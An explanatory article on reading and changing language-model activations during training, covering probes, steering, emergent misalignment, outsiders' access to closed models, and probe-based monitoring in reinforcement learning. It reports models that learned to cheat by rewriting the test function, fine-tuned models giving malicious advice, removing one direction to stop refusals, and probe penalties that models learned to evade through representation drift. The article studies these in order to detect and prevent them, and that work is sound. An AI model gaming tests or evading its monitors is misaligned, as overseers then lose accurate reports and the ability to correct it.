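# Reading and changing activations during the training of frontier AI models

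## What does it mean to read or change a model's activations during training?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Its weights are the stored numbers it uses to process every input, and a large model has billions of them. Its activations are the numbers it computes while turning a particular input into a prediction. Training changes the weights. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific set of examples.

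Safety researchers have developed methods that work with a model's activations during training. Some only record the activations, to find out what the model is learning from its data. Others alter them, or penalise certain changes in them, so that the model learns the useful part of the data but not the harmful part. All of these methods need activation access, which means permission to read a model's activations, change them, or both. Anyone who holds the weights has this access. With a closed model, whose developer does not release the weights, outsiders have only the access the developer chooses to offer.

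### One example, one training step

Suppose that in a training example, a user asks for a Python function that looks up a customer in a database. The function in the answer pastes the text it is given straight into the database query. The code works, but it lets an attacker run their own commands.

The forward pass comes first. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the account of what follows that interpretability researchers now commonly use. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from that vector, computes something, and adds its result back. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) has the update in one line:

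hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + (attention output) + (feed-forward output)

Here hₗ is the residual stream after layer l. The attention part carries information between tokens, so the vector at the end of the half-written query can include information about the customer's name several lines earlier. The feed-forward part works on each token's vector separately. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Elhage and colleagues point out that what one layer writes to the vector stays there until another layer deletes it. So if a researcher adds a vector at layer 20, later layers can read it too. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into one score per token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

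The trainer already knows the answer in the example, and can look up what probability the model gave to each token that really came next. The loss adds these up:

L = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the request and yₜ is the t-th token of the answer. It is small when the model expected the text and large when it did not. A model that normally writes safe code would presumably give the insecure line a low probability, and that line would then supply a good part of the loss.

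The backward pass works from the loss back through the layers and computes a gradient for every weight being trained, which is how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The training program then moves each weight a small step against its gradient. Along the way, the backward pass also computes a gradient for the activations, ∂L/∂h, which shows the direction in which the example pushes the residual stream. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) measures this gradient to find out whether a training example pushes a model towards an unwanted trait or away from it.

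If part of a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W to give y, the gradient of the loss L with respect to W is (∂L/∂y)xᵀ. The input x is an activation, and ∂L/∂y depends on activations later in the network. Changing activations in the forward pass therefore changes the weight updates, even if nobody edits the weights directly.

Most of the experiments do not train all the weights. They use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced as a cheaper form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original matrix W₀ as it is and trains two thin matrices beside it:

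h = W₀x + BAx

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered model. A square matrix with GPT-3's width of 12,288 has about 151 million entries, while A and B at rank 4 have 98,304 in total. Hu and colleagues applied LoRA at that rank to two of the attention matrices in each layer of GPT-3, which cut the file for a fine-tuned model from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. LoRA changes little for activation methods, because the residual stream still passes through every layer and the backward pass still computes a gradient at each point along it.

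### Four operations on a vector

The methods combine four operations involving the residual stream vector h for one token at one layer and a direction u, a vector of length 1.

- **Record** h, by copying it out during the forward pass.
- **Project** h onto u. The result is a single number, h·u, which measures how far h points along u.
- **Add** a vector to h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength.
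- **Remove** a direction from h, giving h − (h·u)u. The projection onto u is then zero, and everything at right angles to u stays as it was.

A two-dimensional example has h = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0). The projection of h onto u is 3, adding 2u to h gives (5, 4), and removing the u component from h gives (0, 4). In a real model, u almost never lines up with a single entry of the vector.

Such simple arithmetic can have intelligible effects on a language model, though this isn't obvious in advance. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) collects examples. Tigges and colleagues found that subtracting multiples of a "sentiment" direction was enough to make a model write text of the opposite sentiment. Arditi and colleagues removed one direction from the output of every component in safety-trained chat models, and the models stopped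 refusing harmful requests. This result also gives developers a reason to be wary of letting others use the operation.

### Where the directions come from

The simplest way to find a direction for a trait is to subtract one average from another. Grant and colleagues describe the procedure, which they take from Chen and colleagues (2025). For the trait "evil", they prompt a model to answer a set of questions in an evil persona, and have a second model throw out the answers that do not show the trait. They do the same for answers that show its opposite. Then they run the model on both sets, average its activations over all the response tokens, and subtract, layer by layer:

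v = (mean activation, trait) − (mean activation, opposite)

Chen and colleagues call the result a persona vector. Features the two sets share, such as subject matter and language, should roughly cancel. Any other consistent difference between them will remain, so if the evil answers also happen to be shorter, v will partly reflect that difference in length.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on recorded activations from labelled examples to predict a property such as "this answer is deceptive", then tested on held-out examples. The probe computes w·h + b and compares the result with a threshold, so its weight vector w is a direction. The difference of means can serve as w with no further fitting, and *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) includes a probe built that way alongside the usual logistic regression.

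A probe can be accurate and still mislead. Ferrando and colleagues stress that high accuracy shows a correlation between activations and labels, not that the model uses the information. Testing whether it does requires changing the direction the probe found and observing the effect on the output. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that deception probes can also rely on spurious correlations and raise false alarms on honest answers. Their best single probe improved on the baseline by only 0.032 in AUC, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception, with hindsight, raised the gain to 0.108.

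Persona vectors and probes both require a researcher to name the property in advance. Sparse autoencoders do not. The idea behind them is that a model may represent more features than its residual stream has dimensions, which would explain why single entries in a vector tend to respond to unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, separate network that learns to rewrite h as a combination of a few active features out of a very large stock. In the standard form, training minimises

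‖h − ĥ‖² + α‖f‖₁

where f is the list of feature strengths, usually called latents, and ĥ is the copy of h rebuilt from them. The first term rewards a faithful copy and the second rewards leaving most latents at zero. Each latent has its own direction in activation space, which a researcher can project onto, add or remove like any other, and people work out what a latent stands for by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. The copy is never exact. Marks and colleagues, whose figures the primer reports, found that the part left over accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations.

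### Steering a finished model and intervening in its training

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Researchers first used it mainly on models that had finished training. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) defines it as a small addition during the forward pass "without changing any weights". The effect lasts only while the vector is being added, and a large enough vector makes the text incoherent.

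Adding the same vector during training has a different effect, because a backward pass follows. The trainer computes the loss with the vector in place, so the weights adjust to fit the data with the vector present. The trainer then removes the vector and keeps the adjusted weights. Chen and colleagues use this approach in preventative steering, which steers towards an unwanted trait during training so that the weights do not learn it. Concept ablation fine-tuning, from Casademunt and colleagues (2025), removes chosen directions from the activations throughout the run. Ustaomeroglu and Qu instead leave the activations alone and add a penalty to the loss whenever selected latents move the wrong way. The finished model then runs without any changes to its activations.

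### Emergent misalignment

The experiments need fine-tuning that reliably teaches a model something nobody wanted. Most of them use emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow bad task leads to broad bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, using a data set of 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer containing a security flaw much like the database example above. After fine-tuning on this data, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither did fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational material, which suggests that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than the flawed code itself.

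In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice on health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. They tested each model on 44 prompts and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards humans or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for ways to make money quickly, one model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a score for each answer, also produced the effect. The team took this as a sign that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

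They then looked for that representation by using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. The comparison produced a thousand candidate latents, and steering tests narrowed these to the ten that most strongly controlled the behaviour. They named the strongest the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. If a few directions do control so much of the unwanted behaviour, acting on them during training could plausibly prevent it.

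Emergent misalignment is less robust than its popularity as a test case might suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also induced misalignment by narrow fine-tuning, but found it highly sensitive to minor properties of the data. A few good examples seemed to undo it almost immediately, but most of this effect came from a difference in response lengths. Once response lengths were matched, the models could go back and forth between misaligned and aligned. Wang and colleagues had also found that natural, human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the starting model was already slightly misaligned. A method that prevents emergent misalignment on one synthetic data set has therefore been shown to work only under fairly specific conditions.

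### What a fine-tuning service accepts and returns

Companies with closed models have sold fine-tuning as a remote service. The reference page for OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job* lists what a customer can send:

- the name of a base model;
- a file of training examples, and optionally a second file for validation;
- a choice of method: supervised training on example answers, training on preferences between answers, or reinforcement learning;
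- a few settings, chiefly the batch size, the number of passes through the data and a multiplier on the size of each weight update;
- for reinforcement learning, a grader that scores the model's outputs.

The customer gets back a record of the job's progress, some result files and the name of a fine-tuned model to query. Customers can also send the run's metrics to an outside logging service. Google's service for its Gemini models is similar. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* lists three tuning settings: the number of passes, the size of the adapter (the small trained addition to the model) and the same kind of multiplier. The sample code in Google Cloud's *Fine-tune Gemini using custom settings for advanced use cases* sends the data, waits for the job to end and prints the tuned model's name.

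OpenAI is phasing out even this limited access. Under the schedule in its *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the option in May 2026, and remaining customers cannot start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. Their existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the base models.

Neither company's settings let a customer specify a layer number, a vector or an extra term in the loss, and neither service lists activations or gradients among its outputs. A customer who has found the "evil" direction in an open model can use the idea here only by writing different training data.

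## Who has asked for this access, and what can outside researchers get now?

Researchers outside the AI companies were asking for more access than commercial fine-tuning provides before most of the methods above existed. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, tried to establish what access these researchers needed. Under structured access, the developer keeps the weights and outsiders work with the model through an interface that limits what they can see and do.

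### What researchers needed in 2023

Bucknall and Trager sort access into five categories:

- sampling, which means sending prompts and reading the answers, perhaps with the probability of each token;
- fine-tuning, whether on example answers, by reinforcement learning or with a loss function the researcher writes;
- inspecting the model's weights, activations or gradients;
- modifying its weights or activations;
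- background material, such as details of the training data, or versions of the model saved at different stages of training.

Preventative steering and concept ablation fine-tuning do not fit neatly into any of these. Bucknall and Trager define modifying as something a researcher does "during inference", when a finished model processes a prompt. Their examples are setting part of a model to zero to see how its behaviour changes, and copying activations from one input into the model's run on another. They treat fine-tuning separately, and no entry in the taxonomy describes changing activations during training. The nearest entry is fine-tuning with a custom loss, which they extend to other changes to the fine-tuning procedure, such as freezing some weights. This entry would probably cover a penalty on selected latents, like the one Ustaomeroglu and Qu add, as long as the researcher's loss function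 could read the activations.

Under the taxonomy, researchers may be able to run a calculation on activations without seeing them, which matters for how a developer might grant access. For example, a researcher can train a probe on activations that stay on the developer's servers and receive only the probe's predictions. Researchers can also modify activations without seeing them, and can learn something by switching off a component without knowing what value it had.

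Bucknall and Trager read 66 papers from 2020 onwards to find out which forms of access safety research had relied on. Company researchers wrote 37 of them, and in 26 of those they studied models to which they had internal access. Only one of the 18 academic papers relied on internal access, while ten used open models, five used a company's programming interface (API), and two combined several routes. Almost three quarters of the alignment papers fine-tuned a model, yet none of them used an API. Reading and changing activations was mostly confined to interpretability papers. The sample leans towards companies because the search started from the publications of five AI organisations and then added papers that cited them, so the contrast between company and academic authors is more informative than the totals.

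They also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven, all mainly academics, said that access influenced which projects they took on. One wanted to study how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, but the largest open models were too expensive and complicated to fine-tune. Another was interested in how language models keep track of which name stands for which thing. GPT-4 did this easily but the open models of the time struggled, so there was little point in looking for the mechanism in them. Open models have improved a great deal since then, but the argument still applies to any behaviour that only the strongest models show.

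Eight interviewees complained about missing information. One, who studied how training on some behaviours changes others, said that without the training data it is hard to know whether a model generalised to a worrying behaviour or just copied it. This is a problem for work on emergent misalignment, where Wang and colleagues found that the state of the starting model can affect the result. An outsider who fine-tunes a closed model and gets a bad persona does not know what was in the model before fine-tuning.

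The interpretability researchers wanted the most access. One said that at the current level of understanding "you'd need everything", including full code access. They disagreed about whether a developer could hide the exact values. One thought outsiders could map some well-understood representations without seeing them, while another expected any service that allowed this to reveal a lot about the model's architecture. One interviewee pointed out that the field's techniques already centred on activations, rather than weights or gradients.

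Even so, Bucknall and Trager left activations out of their main recommendation. They proposed a research API with token probabilities, stable model versions, families of related models, more information about each model, and fine-tuning, at least on example answers. Trusted researchers who could show a need would get more flexible fine-tuning. Bucknall and Trager excluded reading or changing internals because internals are sensitive and the methods that use them were immature. The concern about sensitivity is as strong as it was, but the concern about immature methods is now weaker. Persona vectors and concept ablation fine-tuning both date from 2025, so nobody could have asked for them in these interviews.

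### Activation access for safety testing

Evaluators who test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack, have made a more direct case for access to activations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that companies often let these evaluators send prompts and read answers but not examine anything inside the model. Evaluators also get little time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The code also calls for "appropriate" access to the model but doesn't define it.

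Charnock and colleagues try to fill this gap with three levels of access, building on work by Casper and colleagues from 2024:

| Level | What an evaluator can do with the model |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning |
| Grey-box | Also fine-tune on their own data, see token probabilities and observe some activations |
| White-box | Also change activations, work with gradients and fine-tune with a custom loss |

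The argument for deeper access is that test prompts cover only a tiny part of what a model might encounter. A model may have a dangerous ability or a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) that no test prompt brings out. Fine-tuning a model or altering its activations directly can draw out abilities that prompting misses. Charnock and colleagues conclude that deeper access would reduce the number of dangerous models that pass evaluations. They also expect it to increase public trust, because evaluators could check a company's claims. They do not ask for white-box access in every case, but suggest it for models with a step change in capabilities, for release decisions that depend on the evaluation, and for cases where privacy-preserving tools can support it.

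Charnock and colleagues' white-box level comes closer to training-time intervention than any entry in the 2023 taxonomy. An evaluator at this level could change the model's internal states and its "training signals", and could write the loss function. Someone with this access could presumably build preventative steering. But Charnock and colleagues want the access so that evaluators can uncover what a model can already do, and they never describe changing activations during fine-tuning to control what it learns. An evaluator mostly needs a few weeks with one model shortly before release, whereas someone developing a training method needs to train the same model many times, with and without the intervention.

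### The 2026 argument about insiders and outsiders

By the middle of 2026 some outside safety researchers were also worried about access to the models themselves. Anthropic had initially given Claude Mythos 5 to a limited group of organisations, apparently mostly technology companies and operators of critical infrastructure, and most safety researchers did not qualify. Some argued that equal access for outsiders should be among the safety community's top priorities for the next six to twelve months, because much useful safety work happens outside the companies and would fall behind if only employees could use the best models.

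Fine-tuning was a minor concern in this argument, and activations were not part of it. The reasoning was that companies already tune their internal models well for tasks such as coding, so outsiders who got those models would get most of the benefit. The larger concerns were models that companies never release, long delays between internal use and release, safeguards that block legitimate work, and cost.

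The reply was that all this concerns people who use AI models to speed up their work, while people who study the models need other things, above all fine-tuning, access to internals and the ability to write the start of a model's answer. According to the reply, access for study matters about as much as access for use. I think this distinction is right, and it explains why a campaign for access can succeed without helping researchers use the methods covered here. A researcher could have unlimited use of the most capable model in the world and still have no way to read its residual stream.

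Supporters of wider access also predicted that as companies hire more people and their models become more dangerous, they will want internal tools that stay safe even if an employee is hostile. A fine-tuning interface built to that standard would be much easier to open to outsiders. If there were, for example, a fifth as many outsiders as employees with access, they might add little to the total risk. These supporters conceded that such an interface could still leak trade secrets and allow misuse. Nothing obliges a company that builds one to open it to outsiders.

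None of these requests, made from 2023 to 2026, explicitly includes intervention inside a training run. Bucknall and Trager list fine-tuning and activations as separate items and recommend only fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues ask for both for use in evaluation. The 2026 reply also lists both, but doesn't specify that a researcher should have them at the same time. Under these requests, a developer could offer one service that fine-tunes a model and another that returns activations from the finished model. Researchers could then run probes on the model before and after training, and on any saved versions in between. They still could not use preventative steering, because the steering vector has to be in place when the trainer computes the loss.

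### Fine-tuning offers in late 2026

The companies offer much less access than these requests would require. The table shows the closed models that customers could fine-tune, with the date of each listing.

| Service | Method | Models | Listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, existing customers only | Example answers; preferences between answers | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano | August 2026 |
| OpenAI, existing customers only | Example answers with images | GPT-4o | August 2026 |
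| OpenAI, existing customers only | Reinforcement learning | o4-mini | August 2026 |
| Microsoft | Reinforcement learning, private preview | GPT-5 | May 2026 |
| Amazon, for Anthropic | Example answers | Claude 3 Haiku | July 2026 |
| Google | Example answers | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.5 Flash, 3.8 Flash | October and November 2026 |
| Google | Reinforcement learning | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.5 Flash | August 2026 |

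The OpenAI rows come from OpenAI's *Model optimization*, and the access they describe is already shrinking. OpenAI had scheduled the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano for removal on 23 October 2026. Since July, organisations have also been able to start a new fine-tuning job only if they have used a fine-tuned model within the previous 60 days. Eight days after the final cut-off for new jobs in January 2027, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with every fine-tuned version of them. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, and after January nobody outside OpenAI will be able to repeat that experiment on OpenAI's platform. Bucknall and Trager asked for stable versions to prevent this kind of loss.

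Reinforcement learning was always the most limited part of OpenAI's offer. The forum post *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible* describes an early version that worked only on o4-mini and only for single exchanges, so researchers could not use it to train a model on tasks that take many steps in an environment. In August 2026, o4-mini was still the only model listed.

Microsoft also sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its own cloud service. In May 2026, it listed largely the same models, plus GPT-5 in a private preview. GPT-5 is the newest OpenAI model in any of these listings, and OpenAI plans to retire that version from its own API on 11 December 2026. Microsoft has promised to keep fine-tuned GPT-4o models running until 31 March 2027, but customers had to sign up by 31 March 2026 to fine-tune GPT-4o there.

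Outside researchers have had even less access to Anthropic's models. According to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024), Bedrock was then the only fully managed service that could fine-tune a Claude model. Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest model in its generation, and AWS still listed it as tunable in July 2026, by which time Anthropic had released several newer generations. The service is for businesses, such as Thomson Reuters and a company with telecommunications work, both cited in Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock*. An alignment researcher could use it to test whether a data set changes the behaviour of an old, small Claude model.

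Google is the only one of the three whose offer grew in late 2026. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list the full release of fine-tuning for three Gemini 3 models in October and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. Customers can also train on preferences between answers, as Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* explains. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes the reinforcement learning option. The model writes several answers, the customer's reward function scores them, and the service updates an adapter to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward function can be Python code or another model.

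A custom reward function gives researchers some control over training, but it differs from the custom loss that Bucknall and Trager describe. It scores the text of an answer and does not receive the activations that produced that text. A researcher could use it to penalise a model for writing something malicious, but not for activating a "toxic persona" latent while writing something harmless.

Google's newest and strongest models are also missing from its fine-tuning offerings. The company released four Gemini 4 models in October and November 2026 but announced no fine-tuning for any of them in its release notes for those weeks. In December 2025, Google Cloud still offered fine-tuning for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from its larger Pro line, but all the tuning it announced in autumn 2026 was for the smaller Flash models.

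### Special access and the reasons for refusing more

Companies sometimes give selected outsiders more access than they sell to the public. METR, which evaluates AI models, has said OpenAI let it test GPT-5.6 Sol before release without the usual safeguards. OpenAI also reportedly gave many outside researchers access to the base version of GPT-4, from before it was trained as an assistant. This access varies by company and model. In mid-2026, Apollo Research did not have access to a version of Claude Fable without Anthropic's restrictions on AI research.

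Companies have set up more regular arrangements for security work. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lifts some default restrictions on Claude for organisations that do defensive security work, and Google's Fairwind Program gives approved users versions of Gemini that refuse fewer security requests. These programmes show that companies can vet outsiders and give them a riskier product, though in these cases the product is only a model that answers more questions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have any public programme that lets outside researchers read or change a closed model's activations, during training or afterwards. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an academic service for running activation experiments remotely, works with open models.

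Developers have said little in public about why they limit access. OpenAI's notice to customers about ending fine-tuning gives no reason. Its clearest explanation for secrecy is in the older GPT-4 technical report, which cites competition and safety as reasons for withholding the model's size, architecture and training method. OpenAI was not discussing access to activations, but both reasons would naturally extend to them, since activations can reveal a good deal about architecture.

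The fuller lists of reasons for restricting access come from people who want to widen it. Bucknall and Trager mention theft of the model, the spread of dangerous capabilities, legal trouble over training data, and the cost of computing and staff. Charnock and colleagues add that companies may have few people who know how to set up secure access, and that those people may be busy. They think companies can deal with most of these problems by borrowing practices from industries where outside inspection is routine, such as accounts that expire automatically and a staff member who looks after the evaluators. These measures suit a visiting evaluator better than a researcher who wants to change the training process, because that researcher's code would have to run inside the developer's training system.

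## What can probes reveal during a training run?

A developer can use activation access to monitor a model during training without intervening. The developer fits a probe before training starts and applies it unchanged as the model's weights change. With a difference-of-means probe, the score for a text is the projection of its activations onto the probe's direction, at one token or averaged over several. The developer can keep the score and discard the activations, which saves a lot of storage.

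Developers can save copies of the weights during training (checkpoints) and run the same texts through each one. Because the texts stay the same, any change in a probe's score comes from the weights. Anthropic did a similar comparison for Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model in April 2026. It ran the same partial transcripts through the model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Most emotion vectors gave similar readings before and after. Persona vectors linked to rigour gave higher readings after post-training, which fits with the model having learned to deliberate before acting.

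In reinforcement learning the model writes its own training responses, so the developer can also score each response as it arrives. This can pick up a problem at the step where it begins, but the scores are harder to interpret because the text and the weights change together. Suppose s₀ is the score from the original model and s₁ the score from the current one, and y₀ and y₁ are typical responses from each. Then

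s₁(y₁) − s₀(y₀) = [s₀(y₁) − s₀(y₀)] + [s₁(y₁) − s₀(y₁)]

A probe's score can change during training because the model writes different text or because it represents the same text differently. To separate these effects, the developer also runs the original model over the new responses. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) calls the second effect representation drift. If a deception score rises and drift is near zero, the model is probably writing more deceptive text. If drift accounts for most of the rise, the probe may no longer fit the model.

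### Small models that learned to cheat

Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing the intended task. The reward alone can't reveal this, so probes are a natural way to look for it. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) tracked probe scores throughout reinforcement learning runs in which small models learned to cheat at programming problems.

Wu and Tang's main models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, have about 4 and 3 billion weights. On each of 200 training steps, a model wrote 16 answers to each of 16 problems from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises, so a full run produced 51,200 responses. An answer earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. The model could also rewrite the function that ran the tests, though no prompt suggested doing so. This setup gave them hacks that happened often and were easy to label. They don't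 present it as realistic, and say that in practice it would be simpler to remove the model's permission to rewrite the function than to add a probe.

Both models tried to rewrite the tests from the start, but for about ten steps most attempts failed because their own code could not pass the new tests. They then went back to trying to solve the problems, with little success. From about step 25 they began rewriting the tests again, this time replacing them with print statements, and cheating became their main strategy. Wu and Tang saw this pattern with all five random seeds. The models seem to return to cheating because they earn too little reward from honest solutions. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could count towards each update, cheating came back sooner. With easier problems, Phi never went back to cheating.

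### What the scores picked up

Wu and Tang built directions for taking shortcuts, deception, and awareness of being evaluated. For each concept, they wrote 80 pairs of closely matched sentences, none of them about programming. In one shortcut pair, a metric counts closed support tickets, and the speaker closes tickets without fixing anything in one sentence and fixes the underlying problem in the other. Each direction is the difference between the mean activations for the two sides of the pairs, taken at the last token of each sentence in layers 60 to 75% of the way through the model. They used 60 pairs to find each direction and the other 20 to check it, and every direction ranked all 20 correctly.

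A direction from the original model is useful later only if it still has the same meaning. To test this, Wu and Tang fitted the directions again from scratch on a model trained without access to the tests, and on another trained with access. They compared the new directions with the old ones by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It was at least 0.99 in every comparison, which means an angle of about 8 degrees or less. The model that had learned to cheat still represented the difference between the paired sentences almost exactly as the original model did, so Wu and Tang could use their original probe for the whole run. This is reassuring, but the runs were short, and nothing in them rewarded or penalised the models for their activations.

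The average shortcut score stayed flat throughout training when the models had no access to the tests, but rose along with the rate of cheating when they did. Shortcut scores separated cheating answers from the rest with an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for directions for wordiness, formality and code style. Deception scores rose slightly, but those of cheating and honest answers overlapped a lot. Evaluation-awareness scores rose for Phi and hardly changed for Llama.

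Wu and Tang take this as a sign that the models represented cheating as opportunism rather than deliberate strategy. The sentence pairs suggest a simpler explanation. Their example shortcut sentences describe someone gaming a metric, which is what the models were doing, while the deception sentences are mostly about hidden intentions.

The direction came from sentences about support tickets and satisfaction surveys, so it is still impressive that it carried over to Python code. But the hacks in this experiment all rewrote the test function, which a simple text search could have found, so the result doesn't show that activations can be used to detect cheating that isn't visible in the text. Wu and Tang also don't report that the score rose before the cheating did, so they show that it can measure cheating, but not that it can give early warning.

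### Using the score to change the reward

Wu and Tang then used the shortcut score to change what the models learned. They trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares answers to the same problem with one another. An answer with reward r has the advantage

A = (r − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

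Their method, Advantage Modification, lowers the reward of suspicious answers before this calculation. It standardises the shortcut scores within each group, which gives every answer a value z. In the more successful of two versions, an answer with z above zero has its reward changed to

r′ = r × (1 − α · sigmoid(z))

where the sigmoid function turns any positive number into a value between one half and 1. Answers that score below average keep their full reward, so a very low score earns no bonus.

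With α = 2, the strength Wu and Tang chose, what they call a discount makes the reward negative for any rewarded answer with an above-average score. For example, if a successful cheat, which earns 3.5, has a z of 1, then α = 1 cuts its reward to 0.94, while α = 2 cuts it to −1.6. These negative rewards probably explain why raising α from 1 to 2 cut Phi's cheating from 84.0% to 24.9%, while larger values added little. In a group of entirely honest answers, roughly half the correct ones would also lose their reward. The harm seems to have been small, since models trained this way without access to the tests solved about as many problems as models trained normally.

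Wu and Tang write that the score comes from the activation at the last token of the prompt. But all 16 answers to a problem share a prompt, so they would all get the same score and no penalty. Presumably Wu and Tang used the last token of the answer instead.

The table gives their main results as percentages. They measured cheating with access to the tests and problem-solving without it.

| Training condition | Phi cheated | Phi solved | Llama cheated | Llama solved |
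|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to tests, no intervention | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| Access, shortcut direction removed during generation | 72.3 | 6.1 | 53.4 | 3.0 |
| Access, penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
| Access, Advantage Modification | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| No access to tests, no intervention | 2.5 | 15.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |

Advantage Modification did best of the interventions, and it also cut cheating from 79.0% to 18.1% in Qwen3-4B and from 75.2% to 16.0% in Qwen3-8B. A judge with no access to activations, Claude 4.5 Haiku, got most of the same benefit. Wu and Tang give no error bars and didn't run the judge on the Qwen3 models. They attribute the judge's weaker result to its acting only at inference time, which is odd because they also call it a penalty, which suggests it acted during training. The study is therefore only weak evidence that reading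 activations works better than reading text.

Removing the direction during generation had much less effect on Wu and Tang's models than a similar technique had on a finished model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) read the activations of Qwen3.5-27B during long programming tasks whose tests were deliberately wrong, and capped the projection onto a "hacking" direction whenever it passed a threshold. Cheating fell from 27% to 3% or less, with little loss of ability, although written instructions against cheating did as well, at 2%. Meek and colleagues intervened only while the model generated text and did not train against their monitors, which may explain the difference. Wu and Tang's models kept learning while the direction was removed, so their weights could adapt, much as misalignment can return when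 a trainer blocks selected latents.

### What happens to a probe when the reward depends on it

Wong and colleagues gave probe penalties a harder test. Like Wu and Tang, they read activations during reinforcement learning and acted on them before the weights changed. Their programming setup was nearly identical to Wu and Tang's, but they trained Qwen3-4B for 400 steps with ten seeds per condition. Their probe was a small network trained on data from other settings, with a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of honest validation examples. They subtracted a penalty from the reward of each response the probe flagged. Most runs still ended in reward hacking, and the finished models solved slightly fewer problems than before training.

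The probe's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work. Wong and colleagues showed this with artificial monitors whose labels were correct except for random errors. Monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as real probes and judges that were equally or more accurate before training. A model can't learn anything from random errors, but a real probe makes the same mistakes repeatedly, so training can favour the responses it gets wrong.

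They also found representation drift in the penalised runs. Later in training, the trained model's activations scored lower than the original model's on the same text, so the score had become less meaningful. Wu and Tang's cosine comparison could not have detected this drift, because it included no model trained with a penalty. Together, the two studies suggest that a concept direction stays stable in ordinary training but may not when the reward depends on it. The drop in cheating that Wu and Tang report is still real, because they measured it by counting rewritten tests, not by using the probe. They don't report whether the shortcut score still separated cheating from honest answers after Advantage Modification.

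The effect of using a probe in training depends heavily on what the trainer does with a flagged response. Wong and colleagues compared fixed penalties, penalties proportional to the probe's score, and screening, which drops the response from the update so that the model learns nothing from it. Penalties that made up a larger share of the reward suppressed more cheating but caused more drift. With proportional penalties at the highest weight, 40% of runs collapsed into wrong answers. Screening with a probe caused no drift, though some models still learned to cheat in ways the probe had always recognised poorly.

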